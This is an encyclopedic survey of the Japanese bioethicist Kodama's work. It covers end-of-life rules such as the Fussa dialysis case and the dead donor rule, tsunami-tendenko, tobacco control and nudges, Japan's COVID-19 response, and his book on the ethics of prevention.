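A terminal-only rule allows certain end-of-life choices only for terminally ill patients. Kodama gave talks on Japan's version in September 2024 and February 2025. In the first, *Should We Keep or Drop the Terminal-Only Rule?*, he argued for dropping the rule, starting from a case at a public hospital in Fussa, in western Tokyo.

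In August 2018 a 44-year-old woman with kidney disease stopped dialysis there. Her doctor had offered other options, including a permanent catheter. She understood that she would die within about two weeks, talked it over with her husband and the staff several times, and signed a consent form. The next day, in pain and struggling to breathe, she took back her decision. Nurses calmed her and the doctor gave her a sedative. According to the hospital's report and local officials, she then asked only for relief from breathlessness and didn't insist on dialysis. The doctor didn't restart it, and she died a week after stopping. With dialysis she could have lived at least another six months.

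The Japanese Society for Dialysis Therapy criticised the hospital in 2019. Kodama reconstructs the reasoning behind the rules like this:

1. Doctors may stop life-sustaining treatment only for patients in the final stage of life.
2. Patients on dialysis are not in the final stage, unless their prognosis is very poor.
3. So doctors may not stop dialysis for most of these patients.

In 2020 the society changed the second premise. Under its new recommendations, patients who need permanent dialysis enter the final stage of life when they ask to stop, provided a doctor confirms the diagnosis and the patients accept it. Members of the society later applied this to the woman in Fussa and found that she had been in the final stage after all. The society also prefers to call forgoing dialysis *miawase*, a word that suggests holding off for now and perhaps starting again, according to slides from the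 East Asian project at Kyoto University.

Kodama thinks the new definition is incoherent. Under it, if two patients' kidneys are in the same condition, only the one who wants to stop treatment is in the final stage, and a patient who keeps changing his mind moves in and out of that stage with no change in his body. Stage 4 cancer, by comparison, does not begin when the patient accepts the diagnosis. A healthy person who gives up food and drink will also die soon, but is not in the final stage of life.

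If asking to stop dialysis is enough to make a patient terminal, the rule no longer excludes anybody it was meant to exclude. Kodama points out that the same logic would seem to cover people with MND. A defender of the society could answer that a prognosis always depends on treatment, so it isn't very surprising if a decision to stop dialysis changes it. That makes the case of the two identical patients less odd, but it doesn't fix this problem with the rule.

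He proposes giving up the first premise and recognising a right to refuse treatment, even when refusal means death. Both dialysis patients may then choose, and doctors can keep "final stage" as a medical term. In a two-part newspaper article in March 2019, Tanaka and Kodama had already considered the Fussa case, first within the existing framework and then beyond it.

BMJ's *Considering the ethics of sedation* (2026) argues that if only a patient's autonomy and benefit mattered, doctors would have to be free to perform euthanasia as well. Anyone who wants to allow withdrawal of treatment but forbid euthanasia therefore needs a further principle, such as double effect, which forbids intending a death but can allow one as a foreseen side effect. Kodama could reply that a right to refuse treatment is a right to be left alone and doesn't entitle anyone to a lethal injection. But that reply depends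 on the difference between stopping treatment and killing, and Japanese doctors who are reluctant to turn off a ventilator have long made roughly the same argument.

The other worry, which comes from patients, is that people with long-term illnesses might feel under pressure to "consent". The 2020 paper concedes this risk, and Japan's association for people with ALS, the most common form of MND, opposed the 2012 bill. A terminal-only rule protects these patients crudely, by taking the choice away. If Japan drops it, hospitals will need good procedures for checking that patients refuse treatment freely and for letting them change their minds. The woman in Fussa had given full consent on paper, but it was hard to establish what she wanted a day later.

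### The dead donor rule

In the 2024 talk, Kodama likens the terminal-only rule to the dead donor rule, on which he had published a paper in 2007. Under the dead donor rule, taking organs must not cause the donor's death. A donor whose heart is still beating has a brain that has stopped working and a body kept going by a ventilator. The surgeon must therefore be sure that the donor is already dead before removing the heart. People who doubt that such donors are dead but want heart transplants to continue can either stretch the definition of death or give up the rule and rely on consent.

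Japan's 1997 transplant law closely parallels the dialysis case. It let doctors treat brain death as death only for people who had agreed in writing to the diagnosis and to donation, so a donor was legally dead while a patient with the same injury who had not agreed was legally alive. In both cases, a choice decided what looks like a medical fact, and an awkward rule stayed in place.

The ethicist Takeshi Kuramochi argued that transplant medicine follows the dead donor rule less than it appears to. He takes the rule to mean that organs must come from the dead, so every living donation breaks it. He cites reports that about 1 percent of people who give part of their liver to an adult die, as do 0.03 percent of kidney donors. A narrower version of the rule forbids only causing death, and so allows most living donations. The usual argument for keeping the rule is that it protects trust, since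 people may stop signing donor cards if they think a surgeon could kill them for their organs, even with consent. A utilitarian would want evidence for this prediction. In 2008 Kodama followed Kuramochi's paper with a survey of the American dispute over how to define death.

### Books, a comic and an online course

Kodama has presented much of this material in books for non-specialists. Tanaka and Kodama wrote *End of Life Choices* (終の選択, 2017) after several years of writing papers together on end-of-life law and policy, mostly in Britain. Kodama also edited 京大式臨床倫理のトリセツ (a Kyoto University "user's manual" for clinical ethics, 2023) for hospital staff, with Keiko Sato, Sayaka Takenouchi and Yumi Matsumura.

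Kodama made the bioethics comic マンガで学ぶ生命倫理 (2013) with the artist Natsutaka. It came out in English in 2018 as *Exploring Bioethics through Manga*. He is also an instructor on edX, a platform for open online courses (MOOCs), and in January 2023 he gave a talk called "Mooc, Manga, and Bioethics".

In 2007 Kodama and Akabayashi translated *Medical Ethics*, a short introduction by Tony Hope of Oxford, for the publisher Iwanami. In 2020 Iwanami published another Kodama translation, *Super-introduction to Medical Ethics*. It is almost certainly the second edition of the same book, which Hope revised with Michael Dunn in 2018. Dunn later co-edited the 2023 volume on advance directives in Asia.

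## Public health, disasters and the ethics of prevention

People on the Sanriku coast of north-eastern Japan, where tsunamis are frequent, have a rule called *tsunami-tendenko*. *Tendenko* is dialect for "go separately", and the rule is that when a tsunami comes, everyone should run for high ground without waiting for anyone, even family. Kodama defended the rule in *Tsunami-tendenko and morality in disasters* (2015), a short article in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*. He had presented the argument at a Tokyo conference in May 2012, and Eguchi was among those who commented on it.

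### Running without the others

In the manuscript of his article *Tsunami-tendenko and morality in disaster situations*, Kodama takes the history of the rule from Fumio Yamashita, a historian of Japanese tsunamis. Yamashita's grandmother died in the tsunami of 1896 because she stayed to save her baby daughter. In 1933 her son, Yamashita's father, fled the next great tsunami without his family, and nine-year-old Fumio ran up a snowy hill barefoot and alone. When his wife reproached him, the father would answer that it was tendenko. Yamashita told the story to warn against *tomo-daore*, in which a rescuer dies along with the person he is trying to save.

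The tendenko rule became widely known after the tsunami of 11 March 2011. About 1,200 people died or went missing in Kamaishi, a city of about 40,000, but almost all of its 2,900 elementary and junior high school pupils survived. Their schools had taught tendenko since 2005. It is hard to say how much the rule itself contributed, since it was only one part of a disaster education programme and some older pupils led younger ones by the hand as they ran. Kodama also cites a government finding that more than 40 percent of survivors had not fled at once, because they went home or looked for relatives. The figure shows that such delays were common, but it covers only survivors, so it does not show how dangerous they were.

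Critics called tendenko selfish. One mayor wondered whether it was right to teach children to run when they had a bedridden grandmother at home. Kodama replies that tendenko is best understood as a utilitarian rule, because more people survive if everyone follows it. Suppose a mother, a father and their daughter are in different parts of town when the warning comes. Suppose also, purely for illustration, that anyone who runs at once has a 95 percent chance of surviving, and anyone who goes looking for the others has a 30 percent chance.

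| What the family does | Expected survivors out of three |
|---|---|
| All three run | 2.85 |
| The father searches, the others run | 2.20 |
| Each searches for the others | 0.90 |

In the second row, the father's search helps nobody because his wife and daughter have already left, but he doesn't know that. Kodama compares his position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two suspects each confess out of self-interest and get ten years in prison, when they would have got three if both had stayed silent. In a tsunami, concern for each other leads people to the worse result. The analogy is loose because a purely selfish person would simply run, while the father needs to be sure that his daughter has run too.

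The rule depends on trust, which families have to build in advance. Children in Kamaishi repeatedly told their parents that they would definitely flee and that nobody should come looking for them, and teachers asked the parents to keep discussing it until they were certain. A father who then runs is cooperating with his daughter, and may well be doing it for her sake. Kodama calls this an indirect utilitarian justification. People don't have to calculate how to save the most lives, because they will achieve that if enough of them follow the rule of saving their own.

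### People who cannot flee alone

The mayor's question about the grandmother is harder. Suppose, again only as an illustration, that if the grandson runs alone, he has a 95 percent chance of surviving and his grandmother has a 5 percent chance. If he carries her, there is a 60 percent chance that both live and a 40 percent chance that both die. Running alone gives 1.0 expected survivors and carrying her gives 1.2, so anyone who counts only expected lives should tell him to carry her.

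Cato and Oshitani (2025), in *Tsunami-tendenko follows the antiextinction principle, not utilitarianism*, therefore deny that utilitarianism inherently favours tendenko over helping one another. They would base tendenko on an "antiextinction principle", which puts avoiding total destruction ahead of saving the most lives. In the example, the chance that both die is just under 5 percent if he runs (treating their fates as independent) and 40 percent if he carries her, so he should run under this principle. But applied strictly to two people, it would require him to run even if they had a 90 percent chance of escaping together, which seems far too harsh. The principle is more plausible for a whole village, which can recover if some of its people survive.

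A utilitarian could answer that people facing a wave can't estimate such chances, and that a rule with exceptions would make them hesitate. Kodama similarly argues that a rescue worker may already have reached relatives who can't flee alone and whose situation is unknown. That argument doesn't apply when the grandmother is in the next room. Kodama thinks tendenko is the right policy even then, though he adds that few people would blame parents who die trying to save their children. He answers the complaint that nobody could follow such a rule by citing Yamashita's father, who followed it.

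Kodama exempts professional rescuers such as firefighters and police officers from tendenko, because their training lets them help at less risk to themselves. Everyone would be worse off if nobody did that job, and a rescuer who ran would often be abandoning someone to certain death. It isn't clear whether the exemption covers volunteer firefighters. One of them, who had lost teammates as they helped a bedridden woman, said that tendenko was humanly impossible. Kodama also wants towns to plan ahead for residents who can't evacuate alone. This is probably the most important condition, because without such a plan, following tendenko means leaving bedridden people to die.

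The journal printed two brief commentaries, both largely favourable. In *Can self-preservation be virtuous in disaster situations?*, Oakley (2015) found Kodama's indirect argument plausible for sudden disasters, when searching for others can be close to suicidal. The other commentary agreed that tendenko should be the basic principle of evacuation and that communities should teach it to everyone, including children.

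### Smoking and nudges

Kodama's work on smoking concerns whether the state may go beyond advice on saving one's own life, such as tendenko, and make people protect themselves. He gave a talk on the ethics of tobacco control in December 2010 and published a chapter on the freedom to smoke in 2012. He also edited タバコ吸ってもいいですか ("May I Smoke?", 2021), on the conflict between smoking rules and freedom. KAKEN lists four other contributors: Taro Okuda, Rei Goto, Hiroshi Kamemoto and Tatsuo Inoue.

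Mill's principle that only harm to others justifies coercion easily supports a smoking ban in restaurants, where waiters breathe the smoke all day, but it also protects someone who smokes alone at home. Kodama's 2023 essay 私的空間で喫煙する自由について ("On the Freedom to Smoke in Private Spaces") is about places like the home, where the cases are less clear. Under Mill's principle, the fact that a space is private does little to settle whether smoking there may be restricted, because others can still be harmed. Smoke drifts from a balcony into the flat upstairs, and a child in a smoker's living room can't leave.

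A utilitarian can also argue for protecting smokers from themselves. Smoking kills many of them early, most started young, and a large share say they want to stop. If a ban or a heavy tax would leave them better off by their own standards, a utilitarian has a reason to support it. Mill objected to such paternalism because adults usually know their own interests better than officials do, and because people develop by making their own choices. But these are claims about consequences, and the first is doubtful for an addictive drug. Mill also would not let people sell themselves into slavery, because he thought freedom can't include the freedom to give it up. Some defenders of tobacco control apply this argument to nicotine, but the comparison is strained because millions of smokers have quit.

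A nudge is a policy that steers choices without forbidding any, such as keeping cigarettes out of sight behind the counter. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularized the idea, call their position "libertarian paternalism". Hiroaki Itai, Akira Inoue and Kodama re-examined this position alongside classical utilitarianism in *Rethinking Nudge*, a 2016 paper in *The Tocqueville Review*.

Utilitarianism and libertarian paternalism are only partly compatible. Bentham wrote at length about "indirect legislation", ways of preventing offences without relying on punishment, and would probably have liked nudges. Mill's harm principle doesn't obviously exclude them, since nobody is forced, though he might have disliked policies that work best when people aren't paying attention. The main disagreement is over the freedom to choose the worse option, which Thaler and Sunstein want to preserve. A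 utilitarian values that freedom for what it adds to people's lives, and should prefer taxing cigarettes to hiding them if the tax achieves a lot and hiding them achieves little.

### Health inequality

How much people smoke and how long they live also depend on their place in society. In 2008 Kodama published a Japanese translation of a book on this by Norman Daniels, Bruce Kennedy and Ichiro Kawachi, 健康格差と正義 ("Health Inequality and Justice"). They start from the finding that health worsens with each step down in social status, even where everyone can see a doctor. Justice in health therefore depends heavily on schooling, work and income. Rawls hardly discussed health, but they argue that a society following his principles, with fair opportunities and inequalities allowed only if they benefit the worst off, would have much smaller health gaps.

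Poverty plainly damages health, but part of their case is disputed because researchers disagree about whether income inequality does further damage. The book also describes a case that is awkward for utilitarians, in which an anti-smoking campaign that works mainly on university graduates improves total health but widens the gap between rich and poor. Followers of Rawls would object to that, while a utilitarian would have to find some further harm before objecting. Kodama later wrote a chapter on fairness and ethics in health for a 2015 collection.

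### Japan's response to COVID-19

Japan relied more on social pressure than on law during the pandemic. Kodama (2023), in *Ethical Challenges of the COVID-19 Pandemic*, describes a state of emergency, declared in April 2020, under which the government could ask people to stay at home but could not order them to. The only sanction at first was to publish the names of businesses that stayed open. Several governors named pachinko parlours, and gamblers used the lists to find places to play, though most parlours eventually closed. The Diet later added fines for businesses, but most restrictions still carried no penalty.

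Kodama explains why people complied by citing a 1982 article by the American legal scholar John Haley, who called Japan a society of "law without sanctions". The government announces a rule, and if the public accepts it, people enforce it on one another.

To show that this worked, Kodama compares Japan's total cases and deaths with Germany's, which is thin evidence. *Japan's voluntary lockdown*, a study of mobile phone location data, reports that daily infections in Tokyo passed 200 on 10 April 2020, fell almost to zero by mid-May, and began rising again later that month. That fits Kodama's account, but it also fits the simpler explanation that people saw the daily case numbers and were frightened. *The Burdens of Self-Restraint* (2022) emphasises other measures too, including contact tracing, education and consistent public health messages.

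Some people informally enforced requests for self-restraint by abusing strangers who weren't wearing masks, damaging restaurants that stayed open, and scratching cars they thought came from another prefecture. Mill feared this sort of pressure from neighbours at least as much as he feared the police. In 2020 Kodama used Mill's language in the title of an article arguing that such requests produce a "tyranny of the majority" and that public health policy needed rethinking. On this view, a modest fine, which people can challenge in court, may threaten freedom less than a request.

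The 2023 paper also attributes Japan's failures with technology to weak rules. Public health centres received case reports by fax, and their staff typed them into a new national system. By March 2022 about 27 percent of the population had downloaded the contact-tracing app COCOA, and only 11 percent of infections had been registered in it. If those rates were independent, a given contact of an infected person had about a 3 percent chance of getting a warning (0.27 × 0.11). Kodama mentions that his own app showed no close contact in 574 days, but at those rates this is very weak evidence that he had none. Fewer than 4 percent of people had obtained a vaccine certificate through the official app, because hardly any places required one.

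Kodama concludes that Japan could have done better only by using such apps much more effectively, probably with legal enforcement. This is the paper's weakest step, because it shows that few people used the apps but cites no study showing that wider use would have prevented many infections. The paper is a broad overview based largely on news reports and official figures. It calls for international comparisons, citing a one-page 2022 piece, *Understanding Japan's Response to the COVID-19 Pandemic*, by Kodama, Michael Campbell, Miho Tanaka and Yusuke Inoue.

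### Pandemic ethics and bedside ethics

Kodama's book *Covid-19の倫理学* ("The Ethics of Covid-19", July 2022) is subtitled "Public Health after the Pandemic". Public health ethics was a newer and less developed subject than bedside ethics. Kodama noted in 2006 that the American Public Health Association, founded in 1872, adopted its first code of ethics only in 2002.

Kodama's *The Covid-19 Pandemic and Three Problematics in Public Health Ethics* (2021) describes three issues without offering answers: restrictions on liberty, fair allocation, and how far prevention is an individual or a collective responsibility. At the bedside, a doctor's first duty is to the patient, who may refuse treatment and mostly bears the consequences. In a pandemic, however, someone who refuses to isolate may infect others, and giving a ventilator to one patient may mean denying it to another.

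The 2023 paper discusses allocation in more detail. In March 2020 a Japanese bioethics group proposed allowing hospitals to move ventilators from dying patients to patients with better prospects, preferably but not necessarily with the agreement of the patient or family. The proposal was bold because doctors in Japan rarely withdraw a ventilator even at the patient's request. No public body adopted such guidelines. Some officials thought Japan's health system was too good to need them, and others feared the public's reaction. When intensive care beds ran short in Osaka in the spring of 2021, hospitals mostly had to decide for themselves.

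Kodama thinks the government avoided hard choices in other policies too. It sent every household two masks, so a family of six got no more than a person living alone. In 2021 it reached its target of a million vaccinations a day, partly by opening extra venues, but some university students got their first dose before most people over 65 had theirs. Kodama thinks this put efficiency ahead of fairness. That judgement is a little surprising from a utilitarian, who might reply that leaving an appointment unused doesn't help a 70-year-old and that vaccinating students may protect older people too.

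Kodama adopts the legal philosopher Tatsuo Inoue's view that the government was so pleased with its risk management that it neglected crisis management. Risk management tries to prevent a crisis, while crisis management limits the harm once one has happened. Kodama compares the government to people who, when asked whether they would divert a runaway trolley to kill one person and save five, answer that such a thing would never happen.

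One respectable reason for not wanting to discuss such choices is the American philosopher Naomi Zack's view that the same ethics should apply in normal times and emergencies. Kodama doesn't adopt this view, which would make triage nearly impossible, but he takes one worry behind it seriously. If hospitals give older patients lower priority in a pandemic because fewer of them survive, people may come to accept this in an ordinary winter. In the tsunami article he was less worried and wrote that the ordinary duty to help others doesn't apply in such disasters. Both positions may be right, because a tsunami is over within hours, while a pandemic lasts long enough for emergency rules to become habits.

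### *The Ethics of Prevention*

*予防の倫理学* ("The Ethics of Prevention", August 2023) discusses these subjects together with crime and accidents. It followed 43 magazine columns of the same name, which ended in 2022. A workshop in February 2018 had already covered health and policing together, and its report is on Kyoto University's website. Kodama also belonged to a project on public trust in the police, led by Takahito Shimada of the National Research Institute of Police Science, and from 2021 he had his own grant to build an "ethics of prevention".

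Vaccines, security cameras, hospital checklists and sea walls all burden many people now to avoid a harm that might never have happened. When they work, nobody can point to the person they saved. That makes prevention easy to neglect, since people feel a much stronger urge to rescue someone in visible danger than to pay for the wall that would have kept that person safe.

According to KAKEN's list, the columns cover suicide, stalking, sexual offences, cameras, bullying, medical accidents and disasters, and the same moral problems recur across these fields. The most obvious is that prevention restricts people who have done nothing wrong. For example, the police might stop one assault by restraining 20 men, 19 of whom would never have attacked anyone. Quarantine raises the same problem, because most of the people in it may turn out not to be infected. Mill's harm principle therefore needs to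 be supplemented with an account of how likely a harm must be before it justifies coercion.

Responsibility is another recurring problem, and one column deals with whether crime victims are to blame. Advising people to lock their doors prevents burglaries, but it can turn into blaming the person who forgot. The sensible answer is that someone may be well placed to prevent a harm without being guilty of it, and the burglar is no less guilty because the door was open. School bullying is a harder case because classmates and teachers who could have stepped in may deserve some of the blame. In 2023 and 2024, Kodama gave talks on how to divide this blame fairly.

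A late column discusses the precautionary principle, the idea that lack of full proof is no reason to delay action against a serious threat. Its weakness is that precautions can also do serious harm. Moving frail patients out of a hospital because of a possible flood may kill some of them, and people learn to ignore warnings after repeated false alarms. A utilitarian would compare the expected harms of taking precautions and of not taking them, which is difficult without reliable probabilities.

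Several readers discussed the book at a *gappyōkai*, a meeting about a new book that its author usually attends. Kodama's response came out in 2024 as a Toyota Technological Institute discussion paper. A single ethics of prevention may not be able to cover disease, disasters and crime, because suspects have rights that viruses and earthquakes lack, and a method that works well in epidemiology could be dangerous if the police used it. The comparison can still help, since people with an infection also have rights, and health officials have often detained them with fewer safeguards than a suspect would get.

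Seven of the columns were about disasters, and Kodama has continued to lecture on the subject. In September 2021 he gave two lectures on the ethics of disasters at a museum dedicated to the philosopher Kitarō Nishida, one on safety and freedom and the other on allocating resources in emergencies. Kyoto University lists a set of lectures on the ethics of disaster prevention in January 2025 and two talks that March. One talk discussed disaster prevention from the standpoint of the 2023 book, and the other, for a conference on resilient healthcare, was called "The Philosophy and Ethics of Crises".
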